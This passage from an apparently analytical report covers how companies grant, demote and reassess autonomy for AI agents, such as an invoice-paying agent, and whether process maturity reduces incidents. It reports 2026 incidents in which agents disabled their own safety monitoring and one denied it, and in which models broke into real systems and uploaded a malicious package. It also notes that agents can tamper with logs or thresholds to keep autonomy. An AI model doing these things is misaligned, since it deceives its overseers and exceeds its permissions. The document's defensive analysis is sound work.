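The log also needs to record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records which count failures without giving their type can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In the invoice log, "error" could mean that the agent delayed a genuine invoice or paid a false one, so the company needs to count these separately.

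### When to reduce autonomy

AWS uses the term "graceful degradation" for automatically reducing an agent's autonomy when something goes wrong, so that work can continue while people investigate. AWS suggests requiring more approvals, removing some of the agent's actions or, if necessary, disabling it. Suppose the invoice company has promoted its agent to scope 3, where it schedules a batch of payments without approval. The company might set these triggers:

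| Trigger | Immediate response | What the company needs before restoring scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | A clerk approves every payment | A new clean record and new attack tests |
| Somebody adds a tool or data source | The new connection stays off, or a clerk approves every payment if it is already live | A review of the new access and tests that use it |
| A stop drill fails | A clerk approves every payment | A repaired procedure and a successful repeat |
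| Logs are missing | The agent becomes read-only | Complete logs, and a check of the bank's records for the gap |
| The agent pays a false invoice or shows signs of an attack | The person on call stops the agent and revokes its credentials | A known cause, a tested fix and a new authorisation |

Agentic Trust's *Perspective* says that, under the Agentic Trust Framework, a critical incident returns an agent to the lowest level, and switching it to a new model resets its evaluation. Three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level. A fixed number of incidents is simple, but a rate would be fairer, because three mistakes in 200 payments are much worse than three in 10,000.

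Companies can also detect problems before an incident. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically when repeated tests or live results pass a threshold, for example after a model upgrade. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, a pattern of staff overriding the agent triggers a review and possibly a demotion. AWS's scoring system caps the safety score based on the share of proposed actions that people reject, so if they reject 30 per cent, the score can't exceed 70.

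An agent whose score hovers around a threshold could move up and down several times a day. AWS avoids this by requiring a higher score for promotion to a tier than for staying in it. Its "Trusted" tier covers scores from 71 to 90, but an agent needs 76 to enter it and leaves only when its score moves outside that range. Safety has a separate minimum, so a high efficiency score can't make up for a low safety score.

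Demotion creates work for people. At 90 seconds each, checking 200 drafts a day takes the clerk five hours. If the clerk has time for only 80, the company should postpone the least urgent payments, because otherwise the approvals will become a formality. An attacker might deliberately cause a demotion by sending obviously suspicious invoices, then hide a convincing one in the overloaded queue. The company should therefore practise a demotion just as it practises a stop.

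### Who can order a demotion

It should be much easier to lower an agent's autonomy than to raise it. Anyone on the on-call rota should be able to order a demotion without asking the finance director, and software should make obvious demotions automatically. Promotion should need evidence, the approval of the accountable person and a check by someone outside the project. Weber and Taneja's system similarly requires a person to authorise each promotion but lets demotion happen without waiting for anyone. However, they tested how well the system maintained the quality of written advice, not whether these rules catch unsafe agents.

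The asymmetry exists because a late demotion can do more damage than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary demotion takes up about five hours of a clerk's time per day at the invoice company. If the bank sends payments immediately, a late one could cost the company $100,000 an hour at the agent's maximum rate. The company should still record false alarms, because staff start to ignore a trigger that is usually wrong.

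The agent must not be able to change any part of this mechanism. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make it restore its own permissions, and agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring even without an attacker. In AWS's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every action against rules that the agent can't edit. Demoting the agent restores a rule that blocks changes, and in an emergency one rule can block every action, usually within seconds. If one agent passes work to another, the lower of their two levels applies, so an agent can't get round a demotion by asking a more trusted agent to act for it.

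The evidence used to set an agent's autonomy needs the same protection as its permissions. An agent that can delete log entries, change a threshold or recognise the planted test invoices can keep autonomy that its performance doesn't justify. Part of the AWS score depends on the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, and a malicious invoice could presumably influence that text. Basing promotion on outcomes that other systems record would be safer. An assessor can check the protection by using the agent's credentials to try to raise its level, edit its log and switch off an alert, all of which should fail.

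### A permission that expires

Triggers work only if somebody or something notices them. The expiry date in the Security Autonomy Matrix is a backstop. For the promoted invoice agent, the full row might contain:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy for each kind of action | The agent reads invoices and schedules payments of up to $5,000 to accounts on file. Only a clerk can change an account. |
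| Accountable person | The finance director |
| Point where a person can intervene | A clerk checks each batch and can cancel payments until the bank sends them. |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | False invoices could cost up to $50,000 a day, the limit in the bank's system. |
| What reopens the decision | Any trigger in the demotion table, or six months without a renewal |

When a row expires, every action that the agent could take alone needs approval again until the accountable person renews the permission. This is a good default because an agent that everybody forgets loses autonomy instead of keeping it. The extra approvals also give staff a reason to ask for renewal promptly.

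The main danger is that renewal becomes a habit. The matrix's guidance recommends counting renewals that cite no evidence, measuring the time from a trigger to an actual change in permissions, and comparing the table with the agent's real settings. If the table lists a clerk as the approver of payments but the bank still accepts the agent's instructions, the agent's autonomy has not actually been reduced.

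Evidence should expire too. Attackers improve, so the results of an attack test in January may be useless by July. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* doesn't let expired evidence count towards a promotion that depends on it, and doesn't assume that an observation still applies just because it was once valid.

### Whether a company can skip levels

Paulk and colleagues argue that an organisation can't skip maturity levels. If a level 1 organisation introduces a company-wide process before its teams can manage their own projects, the attempt usually fails, because project managers overwhelmed by schedule and cost pressures sacrifice the new process. They give no failure rates and were writing about software projects, but the same thing could easily happen to a company-wide standard for agents if no team has time to carry out its own access reviews.

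Individual practices are an exception. Even a level 1 organisation can benefit from peer reviews, which belong to level 3, though the reviews won't be fully effective until people also do them in a crisis. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly treats the dependencies between its categories as guidance rather than strict gates.

The invoice company could therefore introduce automatic demotion before the rest of its programme is mature, as long as the logging works. If the software demotes the agent only when the log shows too many errors, and logging fails overnight, the software finds no errors and leaves the agent at scope 3. Missing records have to count as a failure, which is why they have their own trigger.

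A company decides whether to skip a scope separately for each agent. AWS allows a company to skip the read-only stage and start at scope 2. Skipping scope 2 is riskier because the company has no record of what people would have approved. If approval would be too slow, as when an agent blocks suspicious card payments, the company can run the agent without letting it act and compare its decisions with what people or existing systems did. This tests the agent's judgement but not how it carries out its decisions, and an agent that chooses the right payment might still send it twice when the bank's system is slow to respond. When the company first lets the agent act, it should set a small limit, perhaps ten payments a day of under $100 each.

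After a demotion, Weber and Taneja require an agent to meet all the promotion conditions again and get a new authorisation. That makes sense after an incident or a model change. It seems excessive after a failed stop drill, because the drill doesn't test how accurately the agent pays invoices. Once the company has repaired the stop procedure and repeated the drill, it can reasonably keep the old payment record.

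### How often to reassess

The yearly reassessment that the Cloud Security Alliance calls reasonable is probably often enough for a company's whole security programme, but it is much too infrequent for an agent that changes every month. With yearly reviews of the invoice agent, a change would go unreviewed for six months on average. At 200 payments a day, the agent would make about 25,000 in that time.

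A better schedule for this agent combines reviews after every change with reviews on fixed dates:

| When | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Before every change to the model, prompt or tools | Automated tests of ordinary invoices and attacks |
| Every month | Permissions, missing logs, rejected drafts and the clerk's catch rate |
| Every quarter | A stop drill and a fresh set of attacks |
| Every six months | Whether to renew the agent's permission |
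| Every year | The maturity grades of the whole programme |

The checks before each change can be automated. In AWS's design, any change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools starts a set of tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an attack test blocks the release. A supplier's silent update wouldn't start these tests, because nothing changes on the company's side. AWS also mixes cases with known answers into live traffic. It checks which tools the agent used and in what order, since the wording of a correct answer can vary. These cases could help the company notice a silent update within days.

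Each round of tests should compare the agent's results with those at launch as well as last month's. If the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every month, each increase may look like ordinary variation, but after a year the rate will be 1.2 percentage points higher. At 200 payments a day, that is 12 extra bad payments in a five-day week.

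## Whether higher maturity means fewer incidents

Companies pay for all this testing and reviewing because they expect well-run controls to mean fewer incidents. Paulk and colleagues made a similar prediction about software in 1993, that results should improve and vary less as maturity rises. Researchers have since tested that prediction on defects, costs and deadlines. Security incidents are harder to study because companies don't notice all of them and attackers respond to what companies do.

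### Software defects at one company

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a single company. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, used twenty years of records from a division building an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. During that time the division rose from CMM level 1 to level 5, and outside teams carried out all the appraisals. Testers found 6,190 of the 7,545 recorded defects before the customer accepted the software, and users found the other 1,355 afterwards. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function.

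Near the division's average maturity, one extra level reduced the chance that a defect was severe by about 2.7 percentage points for pre-release defects and 14 points for post-release defects. The post-release effect is large, given that roughly 60 per cent of the defects in each group were severe.

The benefit before release depended heavily on the kind of project:

| Kind of project | Severe share of defects at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
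|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| More complex than average | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex than average | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Unclear requirements | Little difference between the levels | |

If the same pattern held for AI agents, the last two rows would matter most. An agent that a clerk tells to "deal with this week's invoices" has unclear requirements, so a mature process might help less than expected. The supplier portal, with its fixed fields, makes the requirements much clearer. This is only an analogy, and unclear requirements did not significantly change the benefit of a mature process for defects that users found after release.

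The study measures the share of defects that were severe, which can fall even if the number of severe defects rises. Here the number probably fell too, because earlier research had linked higher maturity to fewer defects overall. For example, if a project's defects drop from 100 to 80 and the severe share drops from 60 to 46 per cent, the number of severe defects falls from 60 to about 37.

In an older, contrasting example described by Harter and colleagues, Hewlett-Packard ran a programme to cut both its total defects and its serious defects to a tenth of their starting levels. After nine years, defects per line of code had fallen to a sixth, but serious ones only to two-fifths, so a larger share of the remaining defects were serious. If 20 of every 100 defects were serious at the start, about 8 of every 17 were serious at the end. The same could happen in security if a better process removes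 shared passwords and forgotten accounts but leaves the weaknesses that a skilled attacker would use.

The main weakness of the 2011 study is that maturity mostly rose with time. The division's tools and its knowledge of the system presumably also improved over the twenty years, and some of their effects could be mistaken for effects of maturity. The researchers checked team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases, and none of these made a significant difference. The division also fell from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps a little to separate the effect of maturity from that of time.

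The sample is also smaller than the count of 7,545 defects suggests. The system consisted of about 44 projects, at an average of 175,000 lines each, and each project had one maturity score. A hundred defects from the same project therefore don't provide a hundred independent tests of its maturity level.

### Cost, time and predictability

In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT company. They found that higher maturity took extra effort but improved quality, and that the time saved on fixing defects outweighed the extra work.

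A conference paper on the same question gives figures. Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, estimated that a 1 per cent improvement in quality shortened development time by 0.45 per cent and reduced effort by 0.61 per cent. For a 10 per cent improvement in quality, a project of 1,000 hours would need:

1,000 × 1.1^(−0.61) ≈ 944 hours

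This leaves out the effort of running the better process. The paper also found that each improvement programme raised quality by less than the one before, which means much of the benefit may come early. That supports the Cloud Security Alliance's advice against making level 5 the goal everywhere.

These three papers share authors, and the companies they describe are similar enough that they may be the same one, so the papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

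Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, used a broader sample of 161 projects and tried to separate maturity from the other things that affect effort. One extra level reduced development effort by between 4 and 11 per cent. If the same percentage applied at each of the four steps from level 1 to level 5, the total saving would be:

1 − 0.96^4 = 15 per cent, or 1 − 0.89^4 = 37 per cent

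A 15 per cent saving might not cover the cost of the programme, while 37 per cent probably would.

Maturity may also make results more predictable. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations, all at CMM level 5. Most factors that earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and development time had less influence on these projects. This fits what Paulk and colleagues expected, but the sample included no lower-level projects, so the comparison relies on earlier studies.

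Predictability helps a company decide how much autonomy to give an agent. The company can plan around a stop procedure that takes between 33 and 47 seconds, but not around one that usually takes 20 seconds and occasionally takes an hour. The slowest time must also be acceptable, because an attacker can choose the worst moment.

### Whether good companies choose to be appraised

CMMI's owners have reported much larger gains. *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement* (Gibson, Goldenson and Kost, 2006) collected results from 35 organisations for the Software Engineering Institute, which ran CMMI at the time. The median improvement was 34 per cent for cost, 50 per cent for schedule and 48 per cent for quality.

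Only one of the 134 results behind the medians was negative, a small drop in customer satisfaction from an excellent starting level. Results this good are unlikely to represent all the companies that tried CMMI. Most came from conference talks and papers by the organisations themselves, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations rarely discuss their disappointments in public. They fairly present the figures as proof that such gains are possible, but the figures can't show how likely the gains are.

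The most recent data cover far more organisations but have a similar problem. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) draws on 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025. The organisations reported 83,379 improvement objectives and had achieved 88 per cent of them, though the headline figure of 92 per cent includes those they expected to achieve soon. Defect density, the number of defects for a given amount of software, fell by 22 per cent on average.

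Appraisal teams checked these results, so they are better evidence than unsupported claims. But each organisation chose its own objectives. A team is likely to choose defect density after a bad year, and the next year would often be better even if the team changed nothing. There is also no comparison group of similar teams that didn't use CMMI, so nobody can tell how much of the 22 per cent CMMI caused.

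The appraisals also include few organisations at the bottom of the scale. In 2025, 75 per cent were at level 3 and 24 per cent at level 5, which leaves 1 per cent for levels 1, 2 and 4 together. The appraisals therefore provide almost no evidence of what a company would gain by moving from level 1 to level 2.

A deeper problem is that companies choose whether to seek an appraisal. A company with experienced managers, loyal staff and money to spare is more likely to want one, and it would probably have fewer defects anyway. Researchers call such influences confounding factors. *Evaluation and Measurement of Software Process Improvement* (Unterkalmsteiner, Gorschek and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 148 studies of attempts to improve software processes, including many that didn't use CMM or CMMI. It found no discussion of confounding factors in 129 of them (87 per cent). About half the studies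 relied on comparing results before and after the change, a method especially vulnerable to anything else that changed in the meantime.

A large company could get better evidence from its own teams. Suppose it has 40 teams that run agents but can train only 20 of them this year in access reviews and stop drills. If it chooses the 20 at random, the two groups should be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. The company can give all 40 the same surprise tests at the end of the year and train the other 20 afterwards. This costs little more than training the keenest teams first, which would again make the groups differ in more than their training.

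Together, the studies make it likely that higher maturity improves software quality, at least in large and complex projects. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the largest figures come from the sources with the strongest incentive to report good results.

### From defects to security incidents

Attackers, unlike defects, look for another route when they find one closed. A process that halves the number of weaknesses may therefore prevent fewer than half of the break-ins, because one remaining weakness can be enough. It could also prevent more than half if attackers move on to an easier company.

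CMMI's own data contain little about security. Of the 83,379 objectives that the CMMI Institute counted over six years, only 248 were about managing security, and about 27 per cent of those, roughly 68, concerned security incidents. The incident objectives came from organisations that chose to measure them.

Anyone who compares companies' maturity with their incident records also has to allow for the incidents that companies miss. Suppose a company with weak monitoring has 20 incidents in a year and notices a quarter of them, while a more mature company has 10 and notices 80 per cent:

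| | Less mature company | More mature company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 10 |
| Share it noticed | 25% | 80% |
| Incidents on record | 5 | 8 |

The safer company has more recorded incidents. Better logging can also raise the count within one company, so an increase just after a security programme starts isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Published counts of software flaws can mislead in the same way. In OWASP data reported by Help Net Security, the workflow platform n8n had 57 security advisories, the coding agent Claude Code had 22 and the agent-building platform Dify had 13. These numbers may partly reflect how many people use each product, how hard researchers look for flaws and how openly the developers publish them. A product with no advisories might be very secure, or nobody may have checked it.

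Insurance claims are less affected by undetected incidents, because a company is unlikely to overlook a loss large enough to claim for. Insurers also ask applicants about their controls, so they can compare the answers with later claims. But they may turn away the weakest applicants, and a company's answers may describe its controls as they were a year before the loss. Large companies also complicate the comparison, because they tend to have more formal security programmes and more attackers.

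Serious incidents are also rare, so a convincing study needs many companies. Suppose 4 per cent of less mature companies and 2 per cent of more mature ones have a serious incident each year. Researchers would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A survey of 50 companies could easily miss a difference this large.

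A study of one control can be more informative than a study of a total score. If companies that require a second factor at login have fewer stolen accounts, there is an obvious reason why, and researchers can check whether the stolen accounts lacked it. With a total score, it is much harder to know which part of the programme made the difference, so a company might pay for the whole programme when the benefit came from a single setting.

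The SANS and Cloud Security Alliance models for AI security are so recent that even a company that scored itself on the day of release has less than a year of results. It is reasonable to expect fewer incidents at higher maturity, but there is no good basis for putting a number on the reduction until scores have been compared with later incidents. The levels themselves don't provide the evidence needed to claim that moving from level 2 to level 3 "halves the risk".

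### What surveys can add

Companies' confidence in the maturity of their AI governance, as reported in surveys, often differs from their practice. In the Cequence survey, 92 per cent of organisations were confident but only 34 per cent checked an agent's authorisation as it acted, so at least 58 per cent were confident without making the check. Some of them may have had other good controls, but confidence was a poor indicator of whether an organisation made this check.

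Satisfaction with a maturity model isn't evidence of its effects either. CIO's *The firm behind Healthcare.gov had top-notch credentials* describes a CMMI Institute survey with nearly 1,900 responses. Half the respondents gave CMMI 9 or 10 out of 10 for evaluating an organisation's performance, and 9 per cent gave it 6 or less. But people who spent months preparing for an appraisal have a reason to think it was worthwhile, and companies that gave up on CMMI were presumably less likely to answer.

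Survey questions are more useful when they are about specific events. "When did you last revoke an agent's credentials, and how long did it take?" leaves less room for optimism than "How mature is your incident response?" Researchers can also repeat the questions every year to see whether practice is changing, if similar companies answer each time.

### Four incidents from 2026

Individual incidents can show whether a maturity assessment would have covered the control that failed, though not whether companies with higher maturity levels have fewer incidents. Three incidents in 2026 involved leading AI developers.

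In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, though it thought the agents might only have been too persistent in their tasks.

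Anthropic's incidents happened during tests of its models' hacking skills. The company told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models broke into real systems in four cases. One model also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

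The fourth incident could have affected any company that builds agents with other people's software. In March, an autonomous attack bot put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models. The bot had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credential through a security company's compromised build system. The backdoored package was available for only three hours, but Help Net Security reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

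The table gives the control that seems to have failed in each case, judging by the public accounts.

| Incident | Control that failed | Whether an assessment would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | The limits on what the agent could reach, and then incident response | A document review would confirm that a response plan exists. Only an exercise with an outside victim would show who informs them and how soon. |
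| Weakened monitoring | The separation between an agent and the software that watches it | A questionnaire would probably miss it. An assessor could find it by using the agent's credentials to try to switch off an alert. |
| Anthropic's tests | The isolation of the test environment | An assessment limited to deployed systems would leave it out. An assessor could find the connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside. |
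| LiteLLM | The protection of the publishing credential, and users' checks on new versions | A supply-chain review could cover both, if it asks how soon after release a company installs an update. |

An assessor could have tested the control in all four cases, but a short self-assessment probably wouldn't have. The scope of an assessment matters as much as its depth. For example, HITRUST's inventory requirement covers deployed AI systems, which a company could reasonably read as excluding a laboratory, even though a laboratory may give a model more dangerous tools than any customer would.

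An assessment can also go out of date quickly, because a test environment that is properly isolated that day can be connected to the internet a week later. For Anthropic's kind of test, an automatic check before every run would be much more useful than a high grade from the previous spring. Timing matters for software updates too. A company that waits a day before installing new versions would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor without having to detect it. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so the company needs a quicker route for those.

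A high maturity level would not have covered everything that went wrong. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Maturity levels measure how reliably people run controls, not this kind of behaviour. The company has to test for it separately and assume that isolation will sometimes be the only thing that stops it.

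These cases also can't show which companies are safest. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A developer that had looked less carefully, or published less, would appear to have a better record.

Nor does it help to count how many of the affected companies had good grades, unless someone also counts the companies that had no incident. Suppose 70 per cent of incidents happen at companies at level 3 or above. That sounds bad for maturity models, but if 80 per cent of all companies are at that level, the relative rates are:

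70 / 80 = 0.875 for the mature companies, and 30 / 20 = 1.5 for the others

The mature companies then have incidents at a little over half the rate of the others. No such figures accompany these four cases.

Reporting laws may eventually provide a fuller record. Help Net Security lists reporting deadlines ranging from four hours for major incidents under the EU's rules for financial companies to 15 days under a Californian law. Compulsory reports would depend less on which companies choose to be open, though they would still miss incidents that nobody noticed.

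### Companies that are mature only on paper

Critics of maturity models have long complained that an organisation can earn a level without working at that level every day. Participants in a 2005 workshop by NDIA, a US defence industry association, found that programmes ran at lower maturity than their organisations had achieved and advertised. Appraisers looked at small samples of projects. Participants also asked how a company could keep a level "for 'Life'" when its people and processes change.

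Two years later, Defense AT&L's *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007) listed similar problems. Organisations didn't necessarily use their appraised processes on new projects, and they applied them inconsistently after winning a contract. A customer who had chosen a supplier for its maturity level might therefore get a team that had never worked at that level.

The US Defense Department, for which Humphrey's maturity levels were invented, stopped relying on a supplier's overall level. *CMMI Update for Acquirers* (2007) tells the department's buyers not to ask for maturity levels when they invite bids. They should instead ask for capability in the processes that matter most to the programme, find out which part of the organisation was appraised, and check after signing the contract that the supplier is doing what it promised.

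The same advice works for agents. A customer can ask an AI supplier to revoke a test agent's credentials during a call, or to trace one of last month's actions to the person who authorised it. Neither takes long, and a supplier that has documented the controls but not implemented them will struggle with both. Suppliers can still prepare their best team for the demonstration, so the customer should choose the agent.

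Some critics point to well-qualified suppliers that failed. CIO's example is the main contractor for Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, which worked badly when it opened in 2013. Kirk Botula, then head of the CMMI Institute, replied that companies can learn by trial and error or benefit from proven approaches. This is a reasonable argument for using CMMI as a guide, but it doesn't explain what a customer should conclude from a high rating.

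*The Value of High Maturity to the Customer* gives a better reply. It argues that high maturity makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and that some projects will still go badly wrong. One failure can't refute a claim about probability. But if a level 5 supplier can still fail badly, a customer needs a plan for that failure, just as a company needs a hard limit on an agent that has passed all its tests.

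### When the level becomes the goal

Once a maturity level helps a company win business, the company has a reason to pursue the level for its own sake. In 1993 only one software organisation had reached level 5. Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reports that 86 organisations claimed to have reached it by August 2002. The Software Engineering Institute published a list of these claims but didn't guarantee that they were accurate. Some of the growth must have been real, since companies had nine years to improve, but the list doesn't show how much.

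Level 4 is a large achievement, yet very few appraisals in 2025 were at that level, which may have a similar cause. It seems more likely that companies continue to level 5 because the higher rating helps more in sales presentations than because they find the last step easy.

Microsoft's *Background to CMMI* says that perhaps the biggest failure of CMMI programmes is making a level the goal and building processes simply to pass the appraisal. It recommends aiming for measurable improvement, and reports that companies seem to do better when they improve individual process areas. A company can then start with the area that costs it the most.

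This suggests that organisations can discourage score-chasing by rewarding results that are hard to fake. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching level 3 for stopping agents can get most of the way there with a new policy and a rehearsed drill. If the bonus instead depends on how quickly a randomly chosen employee can stop a randomly chosen agent, the simplest way to earn it is probably to make the agents easy to stop.

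Any measure can backfire. A manager who cares only about how quickly agents can be stopped might restrict them so much that they become useless, or stop them carelessly and leave payments half complete. The company should also check that the work can continue after the stop. Pursuing a maturity level for the wrong reason can still do some good, because a team that writes a procedure to satisfy an appraiser has one it can improve later.

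### Levels based on expert opinion

The minimum levels in published models, and in the invoice company's table, come from judgement. Experts decided that an agent in scope 3 should have a level 3 stop mechanism, and other experts might have chosen level 2. The disagreements over when an agent needs a named owner show how much these judgements can vary.

Most safety rules for a new technology have to be written before anyone has outcome data. The first CMM defined levels 4 and 5 largely by analogy, and researchers later studied companies that had reached them. A company deciding about an agent today can't wait twenty years for an equivalent study. Without a minimum maturity level, it would still rely on somebody's judgement, and others would have less chance to question it.

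But the company can check whether its own grades predict anything. Serious incidents are too rare for this, so it can use failures in surprise tests. Suppose it tests 80 controls in a year:

| Grade before the test | Controls tested | Controls that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Level 3 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

A gap this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, so the grades seem to be informative. If both groups had failed about 20 per cent of the time, the company would have little reason to demand level 3 before granting more autonomy. Testers shouldn't know the grades, because they might go easier on a control with a high grade.

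Such a check could also show that a minimum level is too high or too low. If level 2 access reviews almost never fail but level 3 filters often do, the company can relax the first requirement and tighten the second. Several companies could combine their results, which would give the publishers of maturity models better evidence than reviewers' comments for revising their levels.

### Models that go out of date

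AI changes faster than most maturity models. OWASP's 2025 report on agents was mainly about plausible threats, while the 2026 edition could cite actual flaws and breaches for nearly every category of risk. Help Net Security adds that one of the agent projects OWASP tracks released a new version every eight hours on average. Between two yearly assessments, that comes to:

3 × 365 = 1,095 versions

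No assessor can grade each of them.

A maturity model can require habits that outlast any particular threat. A requirement to test new attacks every quarter and fix what gets through should still make sense when the attacks have changed, whereas a list of 200 attacks to block goes out of date quickly. The Alliance's permission to replace control objectives also helps.

This reply works only if people are willing to depart from the procedure when it no longer fits. Humphrey expected a mature organisation to keep using its process in a crisis. Microsoft's page warns that highly mature organisations under stress may blindly follow a process they ought to change. Both can be right, because Humphrey's advice applied to processes that suit the work, and a new kind of agent can suddenly make a familiar process unsuitable.

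A company can test for this by adding a surprise to its stop drills. Halfway through, the organiser tells the deputy that the invoice agent has passed its key to a service that the procedure doesn't mention. If the deputy finishes the six steps and reports success, they have followed the procedure but left the key in use. A deputy who asks what else the key gives access to, and has the authority to shut that down too, is much better prepared for an incident that no procedure covers.
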